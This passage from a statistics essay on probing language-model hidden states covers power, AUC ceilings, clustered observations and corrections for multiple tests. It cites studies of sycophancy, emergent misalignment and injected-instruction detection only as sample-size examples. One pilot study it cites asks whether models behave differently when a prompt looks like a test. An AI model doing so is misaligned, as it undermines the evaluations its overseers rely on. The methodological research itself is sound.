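In the previous section's example, 100 directions each shifted by 0.2, which gave D = 2 and a best possible AUC of 0.92. A probe trained on 25 prompts per class along those 100 directions would reach a separation of about 1.15, or an AUC of 0.79. Each of its weights is mostly noise, but their combined output still separates the classes well enough that 50 test prompts would almost always reveal the difference.

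The team does not know which directions to use, though. If the same signal sits in 100 of a hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, the other 3,996 add only noise to the probe's weights. The separation drops to 0.22 and the AUC to 0.56, and a test on 50 prompts has about 18% power. To get back to an AUC of 0.79, the team would need about 1,000 training prompts per class.

Unlike in this example, the dimensions of real hidden states correlate, and if a few directions hold most of the variance, the effective number of dimensions is smaller. Researchers can also shrink the weights or reduce the dimensions before training, which helps if the signal lies in the directions they keep. But no training method removes the need for more data. Hai and Li prove that in the worst case the excess error of any learning rule shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes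 four times as many examples.

### When few inputs carry the signal

Often only some of the examples contain any evidence of the property. Hai and Li describe a hypothetical auditor who has to certify that a model holds no gender stereotypes. Her AUC falls when she moves from matched sentence pairs to realistic text, because some of the realistic sentences don't reveal their labels. Each sentence is labeled with the group of the person it concerns, but a sentence like "The person works as a doctor" doesn't show which group that is.

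Hai and Li model the sentences' hidden states as three clusters. In each class, a share α of the sentences carry a marker, such as "man" or "woman", and form their own cluster. The two marked clusters lie a distance s apart, measured in units of the within-cluster spread along the best direction, so s plays the same role as D above. Unmarked sentences from both classes form a single cluster halfway between the marked ones.

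The AUC compares a random positive example with a random negative one, which leaves three cases. Both are marked with probability α², and the gap between them is s. One is marked and the other is not with probability 2α(1 − α), and the gap is s/2. With probability (1 − α)² neither is marked, and the probe can only guess. Adding the cases gives the highest AUC that any probe can reach:

AUC_max(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

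When s is large, a good probe gets every pair right except those with two unmarked sentences, and the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − α)²/2. This equals 0.755 at α = 0.3 and 0.549 at α = 0.05. The auditor got an AUC of 0.55 on her smallest sample, a hundred sentences. If five of them mention gender, even the best probe would score no higher than 0.55 on a model that separates men from women perfectly.

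The table combines this ceiling with the AUC noise formula to show how many balanced test items a perfectly trained probe needs for 80% power at the one-sided 0.05 threshold.

| Share of inputs with a marker | Ceiling, large s | Test items needed | Ceiling, s = 1 | Test items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | about 30 | 0.581 | about 310 |
| 10% | 0.595 | about 230 | 0.527 | about 2,700 |
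| 5% | 0.549 | about 870 | 0.514 | about 10,900 |
| 2% | 0.520 | about 5,300 | 0.506 | about 68,000 |

Here both classes carry markers. Testing for the presence or absence of a property is harder because only the positive class can contain the signal, so the AUC can be at most 0.5 + α/2. This is why the previous section's example, where 5% of the positive prompts shifted by six standard deviations, had an AUC of about 0.525. Detecting an effect that small would take about 3,300 test items instead of 870, unless the researcher chose a test that looks for a few extreme scores.

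Hai and Li also solve the problem in the other direction, for the smallest share of marked inputs that a test can detect:

α\*(n) ≈ 2.05 (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of test items, δ is the false-positive rate and 1 − γ is the power. The z-values are 1.645 for a one-sided 5% threshold and 0.84 for 80% power. Quadrupling the number of test items or doubling the separation halves the detectable share.

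This formula is an approximation for small s. With s = 10 and 300 test items, it gives a smallest detectable share of about 3%, which is too low because the AUC has a ceiling however far apart the clusters are. For s above about 6, Hai and Li use (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)/√(3n), which does not depend on s. They conclude that at n = 300 a signal in fewer than about 5% to 6% of inputs goes undetected.

That boundary gives only 50% power, because it includes only the z-value for the threshold, so even an ideal probe would miss a signal there half the time. For 80% power, the share must be about 9%, or 26 marked sentences out of 300 instead of 16.

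Trained probes need a larger share of marked inputs than theory predicts, because they have to learn a weak direction from few informative examples. On synthetic data with a known separation, Hai and Li's probes reached 50% power at 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical share. The factor may be smaller for the strongly separated markers in real models, since linear probes there detected the signal in 69 of 72 settings with 10%, 30% or all of the inputs marked.

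### Six models and four kinds of bias

Hai and Li tested the theory on BERT (Google, 2018), four sizes of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and the more recent Qwen2.5-7B. For gender, race, religion and age, they built 340 matched pairs of sentences from templates. They also wrote 680 unmarked sentences per category, with "person" or "individual" in place of the marker, and labeled them at random.

When every sentence carried a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and category. With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. The probes detected the signal every time, but their AUC was 0.03 to 0.08 below the ceiling of 0.755. Hai and Li attribute this gap to limited training data.

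The drop follows largely from the design, since nobody can predict a random label. It does show that readers can learn little about a model from an AUC unless they also know the share of informative inputs. Hai and Li also report that the law, using a single measurement of s per combination, predicted the AUC at nine different shares with a median error of 0.015. But the measured separations ranged from 8 to 40, and the predicted curve barely depends on s above 6.6, so the experiment tested the arithmetic of dilution more than the measured separations.

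A perfect AUC does not show how far apart the classes are. GPT-2 XL had a separation of about 40 for age and Qwen about 8 for gender, yet both had an AUC of 1.000. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the template sentences, Qwen's separation for gender fell to 2.8, but its AUC fell only to 0.984.

Three assumptions carry the result:

- Each cluster is Gaussian, and all have the same spread.
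- Unmarked sentences lie at the midpoint between the marked clusters. This was roughly true for 22 of the 24 combinations. The AUC ceiling still rises with α when the midpoint is off, but its exact value changes.
- Unmarked sentences contain no information about the label.

The last assumption failed when Hai and Li tested it. They took unmarked sentences about professions and labelled each by whether men or women dominate the job. A probe trained only on sentences with explicit gender markers predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. The main experiment avoided this leak by using random labels, but labels in a real corpus aren't random. When the labels of unmarked sentences matched the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 at small shares of marked sentences, instead of falling to 0.5. An auditor who counts only gendered words would therefore get the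 power calculation wrong.

A more flexible probe does not fix an underpowered audit. Under the three assumptions, the ceiling applies to every classifier, linear or not. With 300 real examples, a kernel classifier had a median AUC 0.068 below the linear probe's, and a small neural network 0.015 below. The linear probe detected the signal in 69 of 72 settings, the kernel classifier in 46 and the neural network in 53. A null result from a flexible probe on a small sample can therefore be weaker evidence of absence than one from a linear probe, although the flexible probe could in principle find more kinds of signal.

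### Comparing activations without a probe

Probe accuracy answers a broader question indirectly, namely whether two groups of hidden states come from the same distribution. Statisticians call a test of this a two-sample test. The classical one for several dimensions is Hotelling's, which dates from 1931. Let m₁ and m₀ now be the mean vectors of the two groups, and S the pooled covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. Then

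T² = [n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀)] · (m₁ − m₀)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

In one dimension, T² is the square of the ordinary t-statistic. For the fictional team, it is 25 × 0.35² = 3.06, the square of the 1.75 standard errors in the previous section. In many dimensions, T² measures the separation along the best direction, and the researcher does not have to set aside prompts for training.

The difficulty lies in S. For a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the team has 100 prompts to estimate them. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, describe what happens as the number of dimensions d grows relative to the number of samples n:

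- If d is a vanishing fraction of n, Hotelling's test is as powerful as a version that uses the true covariance.
- If d is a fixed fraction of n, the test loses power. As d approaches n, its power falls towards the false-positive rate.
- If d exceeds n, S has no inverse and T² does not exist.

Most probing studies with a few hundred prompts are in the last situation. Two standard substitutes avoid it. One replaces S with the identity matrix, which leaves the plain squared distance between the means, and the other keeps only the variance of each dimension. To get a p-value, the researcher can shuffle the labels many times, recompute the distance each time and count how often it is at least as large as the real one.

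The table shows how this would change the team's chances if the property shifted 100 of 4,096 independent dimensions by 0.2 each. The probe uses half of the prompts for training and half for testing. The distance test uses all of them, and its power is calculated with Kim and colleagues' formula for a known covariance. All three tests are one-sided at the 0.05 threshold.

| Test | Power with 100 prompts | Power with 400 prompts |
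|---|---|---|
| Probe, held-out accuracy | about 11% | about 74% |
| Probe, held-out AUC | about 18% | about 90% |
| Distance between group means | about 29% | about 99% |

With 100 prompts, even the most powerful of these tests would miss the property about 70% of the time. With 400 prompts, whether a null result means much depends on the test.

Kim and colleagues explain why a direct test can detect a difference between groups when a probe barely beats guessing. For a fixed separation between the groups, the number of samples needed for the test grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the number needed for accurate prediction grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A dataset between these two sizes is large enough to show that the groups differ but too small for a probe to learn to tell them apart accurately.

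Kim and colleagues also show that, for Gaussian data with many dimensions, a test based on the held-out accuracy of a linear classifier needs at least √π (about 1.77) times as many samples as the matching direct test. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, give a much higher figure of 6.3, but they derived it from an early draft of Kim and colleagues' work, and the published paper supports 1.77.

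Part of the loss comes from setting data aside for testing. Accuracy also ignores how confidently a probe classified each item, so near chance it needs about 1.5 times as many test items as the AUC for the same power. Accuracy can also take only a limited set of values. With 50 test prompts, 31 correct answers fall just short of significance at the 0.05 threshold and 32 reach it, so the actual false-positive rate is about 3%. This makes the test stricter than the researcher intended and lowers its power.

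In simulations with 40 samples and 23 dimensions, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that direct tests that simplify the covariance usually detected a shift in the means more often than classifier accuracy did. The advantage shrank when the noise had heavy tails. It disappeared when the dimensions were correlated and the signal lay in a direction with little variance, because simplifying the covariance can then hide the signal.

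In brain scans from about 200 people, each of whom heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds, a direct test found 1,232 brain regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound. With the same correction for false discoveries, classifier accuracy found 441 regions, 399 of which the direct test also found. Nobody knows which regions truly differ, but a researcher who used only accuracy would have had null results in 833 regions where the direct test found a difference.

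Direct tests did better in the comparison partly because the simulations mostly shifted the group means, which is the kind of difference those tests are designed to detect. Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when data are scarce and the researcher can say what kind of difference to expect. When data are plentiful and highly structured and the researcher has no clear expectation, they prefer a flexible classifier.

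A direct test can find more than differences in means. A kernel test maps each vector into a larger space, whose coordinates can include squares and products of the original ones, and compares the group means there. It can therefore detect a difference between two groups with equal means but different spreads. Rosenblatt and colleagues use this to reject the claim that only classifiers can find nonlinear differences, since a test can work in the same enlarged space as a classifier.

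A researcher can also keep the classifier but replace accuracy with a statistic based on the probability the classifier assigns to each label, as in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019). The odds from a perfect classifier, multiplied by a known constant, equal the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. With a good classifier and enough data, this test should therefore not lose information the way accuracy does.

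The right test depends on the claim. Someone who wants to deploy a safety monitor needs to know whether this particular probe works, and held-out performance measures that directly. A claim that a property is absent is about the hidden states, so the more powerful test is fairer. A significant result from a direct test does not show what differs. If the prompts with the property are also longer, the result may reflect length, and so may a probe's performance.

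### Planning from a pilot study

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at a sample-size rule for probing in *On the data requirements of probing*. They considered comparisons between two set-ups, such as the same probe on the hidden states of two networks. The researcher runs a small pilot, measures the gap between the two accuracies, and collects enough training data to guarantee that each accuracy lies within half that gap of its best possible value.

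The guarantee comes from a theorem in learning theory that depends on how many different probes the training could produce. For a probe with D + 1 weights, each stored in 32 bits, the paper calculates this number as 2³² × (D + 1), but the correct number is 2^(32(D + 1)). In one comparison between BERT and GloVe, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector, the rule required about 325,000 training examples. With the correct number it would require more than 100 million, which is far too many for the rule to be useful in practice.

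Zhu and colleagues also estimated power by simulation, which is more useful. They repeatedly drew test items, compared the two probes on the same items, and recorded how often the difference was significant. On a verb tense task with about 16,000 training examples, 1,024 test items were too few to distinguish BERT from GloVe reliably, but 4,096 were enough. These sizes are a small fraction of what the theorem required, even with the error in its favour. The recommended sizes always gave enough power, but this is weak support for the rule because almost any very large size would have done so.

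Their advice on small differences is harder to defend. If a pilot shows a gap of, for example, 0.5 percentage points, they suggest that the researcher might fall back on the null hypothesis and treat the comparison as "collapsed", meaning that the two set-ups do not differ and more data would not change that. The researcher can check this by repeating the pilot on new subsamples or on six cross-validation folds, and may infer a collapse if the results are almost indistinguishable each time.

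A small gap in a small pilot shows very little. With 256 test items, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 3 points, so an observed gap of 0.5 points is consistent with a true gap of several points in either direction. Repeating the pilot helps less than it seems to, because a test with low power is likely to fail repeatedly even when the effect is real. A test with 17% power, like the team's for d = 0.2, would miss a real effect all six times in about a third of cases, even if the six samples were independent. Detecting a real advantage of 0.5 points over chance would take about 62,000 test items.

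In one of Zhu and colleagues' pilots, with 4,096 test items, BERT and GloVe differed by an average of only 0.9 points, apparently because some of the probes had trained badly. With 16,384 items the gap was 3.2 points. They also compared a linear probe with a small neural network at detecting whether two words in a sentence had been swapped, and found gaps of 0.7 to 2.2 points. Even 16,384 test items were not enough to separate these two probes reliably. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the comparison had collapsed, but the result is equally consistent with one probe having a small advantage.

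A researcher may reasonably decide that a difference of half a point matters too little to justify paying for another 60,000 labelled examples. But to claim that the true difference is that small, the researcher still needs data precise enough to rule out larger ones.

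## What counts as an independent observation

The formulas in the last two sections assume that every hidden state or test item is an independent observation. Suppose the fictional team records hidden states at 20 token positions in each of its 50 prompts per group. This raises n to 1,000 per group and lowers the calculated minimum detectable effect from 0.56 to 0.125 standard deviations. But the team still has only 50 prompts per group, and the 20 tokens from one prompt share its topic, wording and style.

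### Tokens from one prompt

The amount of information the extra tokens add depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two values from the same prompt. If ρ is 0, each token is as informative as a new prompt. If ρ is 1, all 20 tokens in a prompt have the same value, so 19 of them add no information.

The variance of a sum of m values is the total of their m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. If each value has variance σ² and each pair has covariance ρσ², the mean of the m values has variance

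σ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

The bracket, which statisticians call the design effect, equals 1 for independent values. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. With 20 tokens per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the team's 1,000 values have an effective sample size of about 95.

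| Tokens per prompt | Values from 50 prompts | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 83 | 179 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 95 | 345 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 99 | 459 |

The effective sample size in each group cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, the correlation between tokens in the same prompt, however many tokens the team records. With 50 prompts per group and ρ = 0.5, that limit is 100. Recording 20 tokens per prompt gives an effective sample size of 95 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.41. The team can get the same precision without estimating ρ by averaging the 20 values in each prompt and comparing the 50 averages in one group with the 50 in the other.

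If the team uses n = 1,000 anyway, its standard error is too small by a factor of √10.5, or 3.2. A test at the 0.05 threshold would then come out significant about 55% of the time when the property has no effect. The confidence interval would also be too narrow and seem to exclude effects that the data allow, which makes it too easy to claim that an effect is absent. Correcting the count does not make a null result significant, but it widens the interval. Suppose the observed d is 0.05. With n = 1,000 the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, and the team could claim to have ruled out an AUC above 0.54. With n = 95 it runs from −0.23 to 0.33, which is compatible with an AUC of 0.59.

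Real hidden states do correlate within a text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the average similarity between hidden states at two positions in the same text, in five open language models. The similarity fell as the positions moved apart but levelled off above zero, because each text has an average hidden state that its tokens share. Recording only every fiftieth token would therefore not make the tokens independent. The similarity levelled off at a higher value in deeper layers. The measure combines all directions in the hidden state, so a team still has to estimate ρ for the direction it tests.

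The design effect applies when every token in a prompt has the same label. If the label varies within a prompt, as part of speech does, the researcher can compare tokens from the same prompt. Whatever those tokens share cancels, as in matched pairs, so their correlation makes the comparison more precise.

### Repeated answers and shared templates

The same problem arises when researchers collect many responses to each prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, has 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, which were reused across eight model versions and three guardrail conditions. The intraclass correlation was 0.171 and the design effect 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The paper reports that its confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, but every main effect kept its direction in a test that used the prompt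 as the unit of analysis.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treated the prompt as the independent observation from the start. It studies models that give harmful answers on many topics after training on a narrow set of bad advice. Across three training runs, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned, but the answers came from only 83 prompts. Nadaf's 95% interval runs from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would give an interval of about 26% to 30%.

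Prompts from one template are also alike. Suppose the fictional team wrote its 50 prompts per group from five templates, ten from each, with different templates for the two groups. If prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 50 prompts in each group then provide about as much information as 18 independent prompts, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.56 to 0.94. Using the same templates in both groups would avoid much of this loss of power.

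### Resampling whole clusters

A researcher can also account for dependence without a formula by bootstrapping whole prompts or templates instead of single values. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using AI agent reads. It resamples trajectories, each of which is the full record of one agent run and contains many steps. The procedure draws 20 test trajectories with replacement, keeps every step of each one and recalculates the AUC. The middle 95% of the AUCs from 1,000 repetitions forms the confidence interval. This interval covers only the choice of test trajectories, and the paper notes that it leaves out variation from training the probe, splitting the data and choosing the templates.

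The cluster bootstrap needs a fair number of clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot study of whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, used 20 prompt items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful answers, the standard test gave p = 0.025 and the cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The paper attributes the gap to a few resamples with almost no variation in harmful answers, and keeps 0.025 as its main result. With 20 items and such a large disagreement, the effect is better treated as unsettled.

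The choice of cluster determines what the interval generalises to. Resampling prompts allows for new prompts from the same templates, while resampling templates also allows for new templates. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did both on the same data. They studied how Pythia language models complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", but early in training the models prefer the repeated name, "John". In one experiment, they replaced the output of the components that copied this name and measured the improvement in two ways in each of four models. All eight intervals excluded zero when they resampled by sentence item, but only six did when they resampled templates first.

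In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin compared an even split of attention between the two mentions of the repeated name with the split these components actually use, and set a bound of 0.02 on the difference in the models' output scores. The estimate was within the bound in all seven settings. The whole interval was also within the bound in two settings when they resampled by item, but in none when they resampled by template. In the fully trained 1B model, the interval was −0.015 to −0.003 by item and −0.031 to 0.017 by template. Dahiya and Blondin did not claim equivalence, but a researcher who counted items could have called the difference negligible in that model. The interval by template does not support that conclusion.

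They also warn that some of their template intervals rest on only three or four templates. A bootstrap from so few clusters usually understates uncertainty, so even these intervals may be too narrow.

### Folds and seeds

In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the examples into five parts, trains a probe on four, scores the fifth and rotates until every example has a score. Many researchers repeat this with several random seeds to get different splits. Five seeds produce five AUCs from the same examples. Averaging them reduces the variation due to how the examples were split, but not the variation due to which examples were sampled.

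Hai and Li measured how much this matters by running their complete probing procedure on random noise, usually 1,000 times per setting. The noise had no relation to the labels, so every detection was a false positive. The table compares three assumptions about the standard deviation of the average AUC, where σ₀ is the standard deviation expected by chance for a single test set.

| Assumed standard deviation | Share of false positives at a nominal 5% |
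|---|---|
| σ₀/√5, as if the five seeds were independent | 22% to 32% |
| σ₀ | 7% to 11% |
| 1.4σ₀ | 2% to 4% |

In another setting, they deliberately drew more sentences than their pool contained, so some appeared twice. The three rates were then 37%, 22% and 12%.

A short calculation roughly reproduces the top row. A test that assumes a standard deviation of σ₀/√5, or 0.45σ₀, treats an AUC as significant once it is 1.645 × 0.45σ₀ = 0.74σ₀ above 0.5. Cross-validation widened the standard deviation to between 1.17σ₀ and 1.31σ₀. At 1.2σ₀, chance alone puts the AUC past that cutoff about 27% of the time. The spread widens because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their examples. Hai and Li chose the factor of 1.4 to cover the largest widening they measured, with some margin.

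Treating seeds as independent observations can also produce a false claim of absence. Suppose a probe has an average AUC of 0.52 over five seeds on 300 balanced examples. If the seeds were independent, the upper limit of the 95% interval would be 0.55. With the wider spread from cross-validation, the upper limit is about 0.60.

### Refitting a probe 100 times

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the hidden states of 25 language models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Their probe uses the difference between the two group means as its direction. For each set-up, they fitted the probe 100 times, each time to 1,600 random sentences, and did the same with shuffled labels to estimate chance accuracy. They compared the two sets of accuracies with Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances. They counted a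 probe as successful if the difference was significant after a correction for multiple tests and its mean accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher than with shuffled labels.

The t-test treats the 100 fits as independent observations, but two random subsets of 1,600 sentences from a dataset of 2,000 share 1,280 sentences on average. Fitting 10,000 probes instead of 100 would cut the standard error by a factor of ten without adding a sentence, and a tiny difference would become significant. The result therefore generalises to further random draws from the same sentences, but is weak evidence about new ones. When Li and Kim tested on a different dataset, they scored every fit on all of its sentences, so the t-test also ignores variation from the choice of sentences in that dataset.

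In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio criticised tests that ignore the variability due to the choice of training set. A standard correction from this line of work replaces the factor 1/J in the variance of the mean over J fits with 1/J + n_test/n_train. For 100 fits with 1,600 training and 400 test sentences, this raises the factor from 0.01 to 0.26, which makes the standard error about five times as large.

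Li and Kim's 5-point minimum protects against false positives better than their t-test does. They set it after probing the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is no difference to find. Accuracies there ranged from 2.6 points below the shuffled-label probes to 1.7 points above. Probes trained on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook also worked on many datasets from a separate benchmark, which is the best evidence that their signal generalises.

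The 5-point rule is suitable for claiming that a probe detected a signal, but a probe that fails it may still have found a weak one. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a d of about 0.25, so a weaker signal would count as a failure even if Li and Kim had measured it perfectly. The smallest model, Pythia-14M, succeeded on 13% of the 67 benchmark datasets, compared with 94% for Qwen3-14B. Some of Pythia-14M's failures may be due to weak signals.

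### When the network is the unit

Testing a claim about language models in general requires a sample of networks, no matter how many prompts each one is given. Even networks with the same design differ. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in the random seed, the order of the training data or the starting weights. All nine preferred the wrong name early in training, but their lowest accuracy ranged from 15% to 36%.

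Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether syntax probe accuracy predicts how well a model handles grammar. They trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from hidden states. They also measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, using 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. This gives a precise score for each model, but the regression of that score on probe accuracy has only one data point per model, so n is 32. For the most common type of syntax probe, the relationship was not significant (p = 0.117). They conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes "does not at all predict" performance on these tests.

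To find the smallest correlation the study could have detected, we can use Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation r into a roughly normal quantity:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

SE ≈ 1/√(n − 3)

With 32 models, the standard error of the Fisher-transformed correlation, z, is 0.186. For 80% power, the true z has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 0.52, which corresponds to r = 0.48. The study had only about a 38% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

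The regression's adjusted R², a measure of explained variation, is 0.049, which implies an observed correlation of 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.57. Even for another of the study's probes, whose correlation was almost exactly zero, the interval runs from −0.35 to 0.35.

These figures are correct only if the 32 models are independent, but the models come from about 13 families, including five versions of Llama and four each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5. Models in a family usually share much of their design and often their training data. If each family counted as only one independent observation, the smallest detectable correlation would be 0.71. The real figure probably lies between 0.48 and 0.71.

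Agarwal and colleagues also ran an analysis within each model, with the sentence as the unit. They compared probe scores between pairs the model got right and pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right. This supports their view that probe accuracy is a poor substitute for testing behaviour. The regression also supports it, since even a correlation of 0.57 would explain only a third of the variation among models. But a sample of 32 models is too small to show that probe accuracy has no predictive value.

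## Testing many layers, directions or features at once

Running many tests can mislead researchers even when they count their observations correctly. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found voxels (small blocks of tissue measured separately) whose signal seemed to predict the social content of the photographs. A scan contains thousands of voxels, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests.

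*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells this study and adds a counterpart that replaces the salmon with an untrained BERT model with random weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. At every layer, it tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some tests were significant at the 0.05 threshold. The paper deliberately omitted any correction for multiple comparisons, and its latest version says that a standard correction removes this artefact.

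Correcting for multiple tests does not remove a second artefact in the paper. On 1,000 sentences, probes of a trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not score significantly better at any layer than probes of 100 copies with random weights. Even a random network passes on information about which words a sentence contains, which is often enough to guess its sentiment. Corrections for multiple tests protect only against chance findings, not against comparing a probe with the wrong baseline.

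### Four corrections and six p-values

If no layer encodes the property and a researcher runs m independent tests at the 0.05 threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^m

For the fictional team's 32 layers, the probability of at least one false positive would be 81%. This probability is called the family-wise error rate, and several procedures keep it at or below 5%.

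Suppose a researcher tests six layers and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.018, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.300. Without correction, five layers are significant.

Bonferroni's procedure compares every p-value with 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and only the first layer passes. If each of the six tests has a 0.83% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

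Holm's procedure tests the p-values from smallest to largest against thresholds of 0.05/6, 0.05/5, 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here the second p-value, 0.009, passes its threshold of 0.01, but the third, 0.018, fails at 0.0125, so two layers are significant. Holm's procedure has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never gives fewer significant results.

The permutation test on the largest statistic estimates its threshold from the data. The researcher shuffles the labels of the prompts, recomputes the test statistic at all six layers with the same shuffled labels, and records the largest of the six. After many shuffles, the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed becomes the threshold for every layer. Because each shuffle applies to all layers at once, the maxima reflect the correlation between layers. If the estimates at every pair of layers have a correlation of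 0.9, the threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.021, and three layers pass. The researcher has to shuffle labels at the level of the unit of analysis, so with 20 tokens per prompt, the labels are shuffled between prompts, not between tokens.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. For six layers, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/6. The largest p-value that passes its threshold is significant, and so are all smaller ones. The fourth p-value, 0.030, passes its threshold of 0.033, while the fifth and sixth fail theirs, so four layers are significant.

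| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Permutation threshold (correlation 0.9) | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.021 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.021 | 0.0167 |
| 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.021 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.021 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.021 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.021 | 0.0500 |
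| Significant layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or a form of positive dependence. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. With m tests, it divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six tests. None of the six layers would then pass, so this variant can be stricter than Bonferroni.

The choice between the two error rates depends on the claim. If someone will act on a single detection, for instance by deploying a monitor at one layer, even one false positive is a serious problem. A researcher who wants a list of features for further study can usually accept that one in twenty, or one in ten, is false.

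### What correction does to a null result

With 32 layers, Bonferroni lowers the fictional team's threshold from 0.05 to 0.0016. An observed d then has to be at least 3.16 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Replacing 1.96 with 3.16 in the earlier formulas gives the power at a single layer.

| True d | Power with 50 per group, threshold 0.05 | Power with 50 per group, threshold 0.0016 | Prompts per group for 80% power, threshold 0.0016 |
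|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 2% | 802 |
| 0.35 | 42% | 8% | 262 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 25% | 128 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 80% | 50 |

Bonferroni correction raises the minimum detectable effect from d = 0.56 to d = 0.80, or from an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71. At the uncorrected threshold, a non-significant result at one layer favours "no effect" over "d = 0.5" by about three to one. At the corrected threshold, the ratio is only about 1.3 to one, because the test is non-significant 99.8% of the time if there is no effect and 75% of the time if d = 0.5. Correction makes a detection claim more credible, but the stricter it is, the less informative a null result becomes. A paper is therefore mistaken to report "no layer survived Bonferroni correction" as evidence of absence.

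These figures are for a single layer, and a study has more chances to detect a property that shifts many layers. If the true d were 0.5 at all 32 layers, at least one layer would almost certainly pass the corrected threshold if the noise were independent across layers, and the chance would still be 25% if the noise were identical at every layer. A null result across all layers is therefore better evidence against a signal that runs through the whole network than against one confined to a single layer. To claim that an effect is absent from the whole network, a study has to show that it is small at every layer, which a correction designed to prevent false detections does not do.

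### Why correlated layers make Bonferroni too strict

Because neighbouring layers share most of their content, a chance difference between the two groups at one layer will probably appear at the next too. The Bonferroni correction treats every layer as a separate opportunity for a false positive, so its threshold is lower than it needs to be.

The fictional team's smallest p-value was 0.08, which suggests that its layers correlate. If there were no effect to find, the smallest of 32 p-values would be at least 0.08 about 7% of the time with independent tests, and about 75% of the time if every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.9.

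At that correlation, a permutation test on the largest statistic would set the threshold near 0.011, as if the team had run four or five independent tests. Its power for d = 0.5 at a single layer would be about 48%, compared with 25% for Bonferroni. If the property shifted all 32 layers by 0.5, at least one would pass the permutation threshold about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for Bonferroni. The permutation test recovers most of the power lost with Bonferroni and still limits the family-wise error rate to 5%.

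Correlations are higher between neighbouring layers than between distant ones, and the permutation test accounts for this without the researcher having to estimate anything. Some researchers instead test only every fourth layer, which takes less compute and reduces the number of tests but can miss a signal that is strong only in the skipped layers.

### Pooling weak effects

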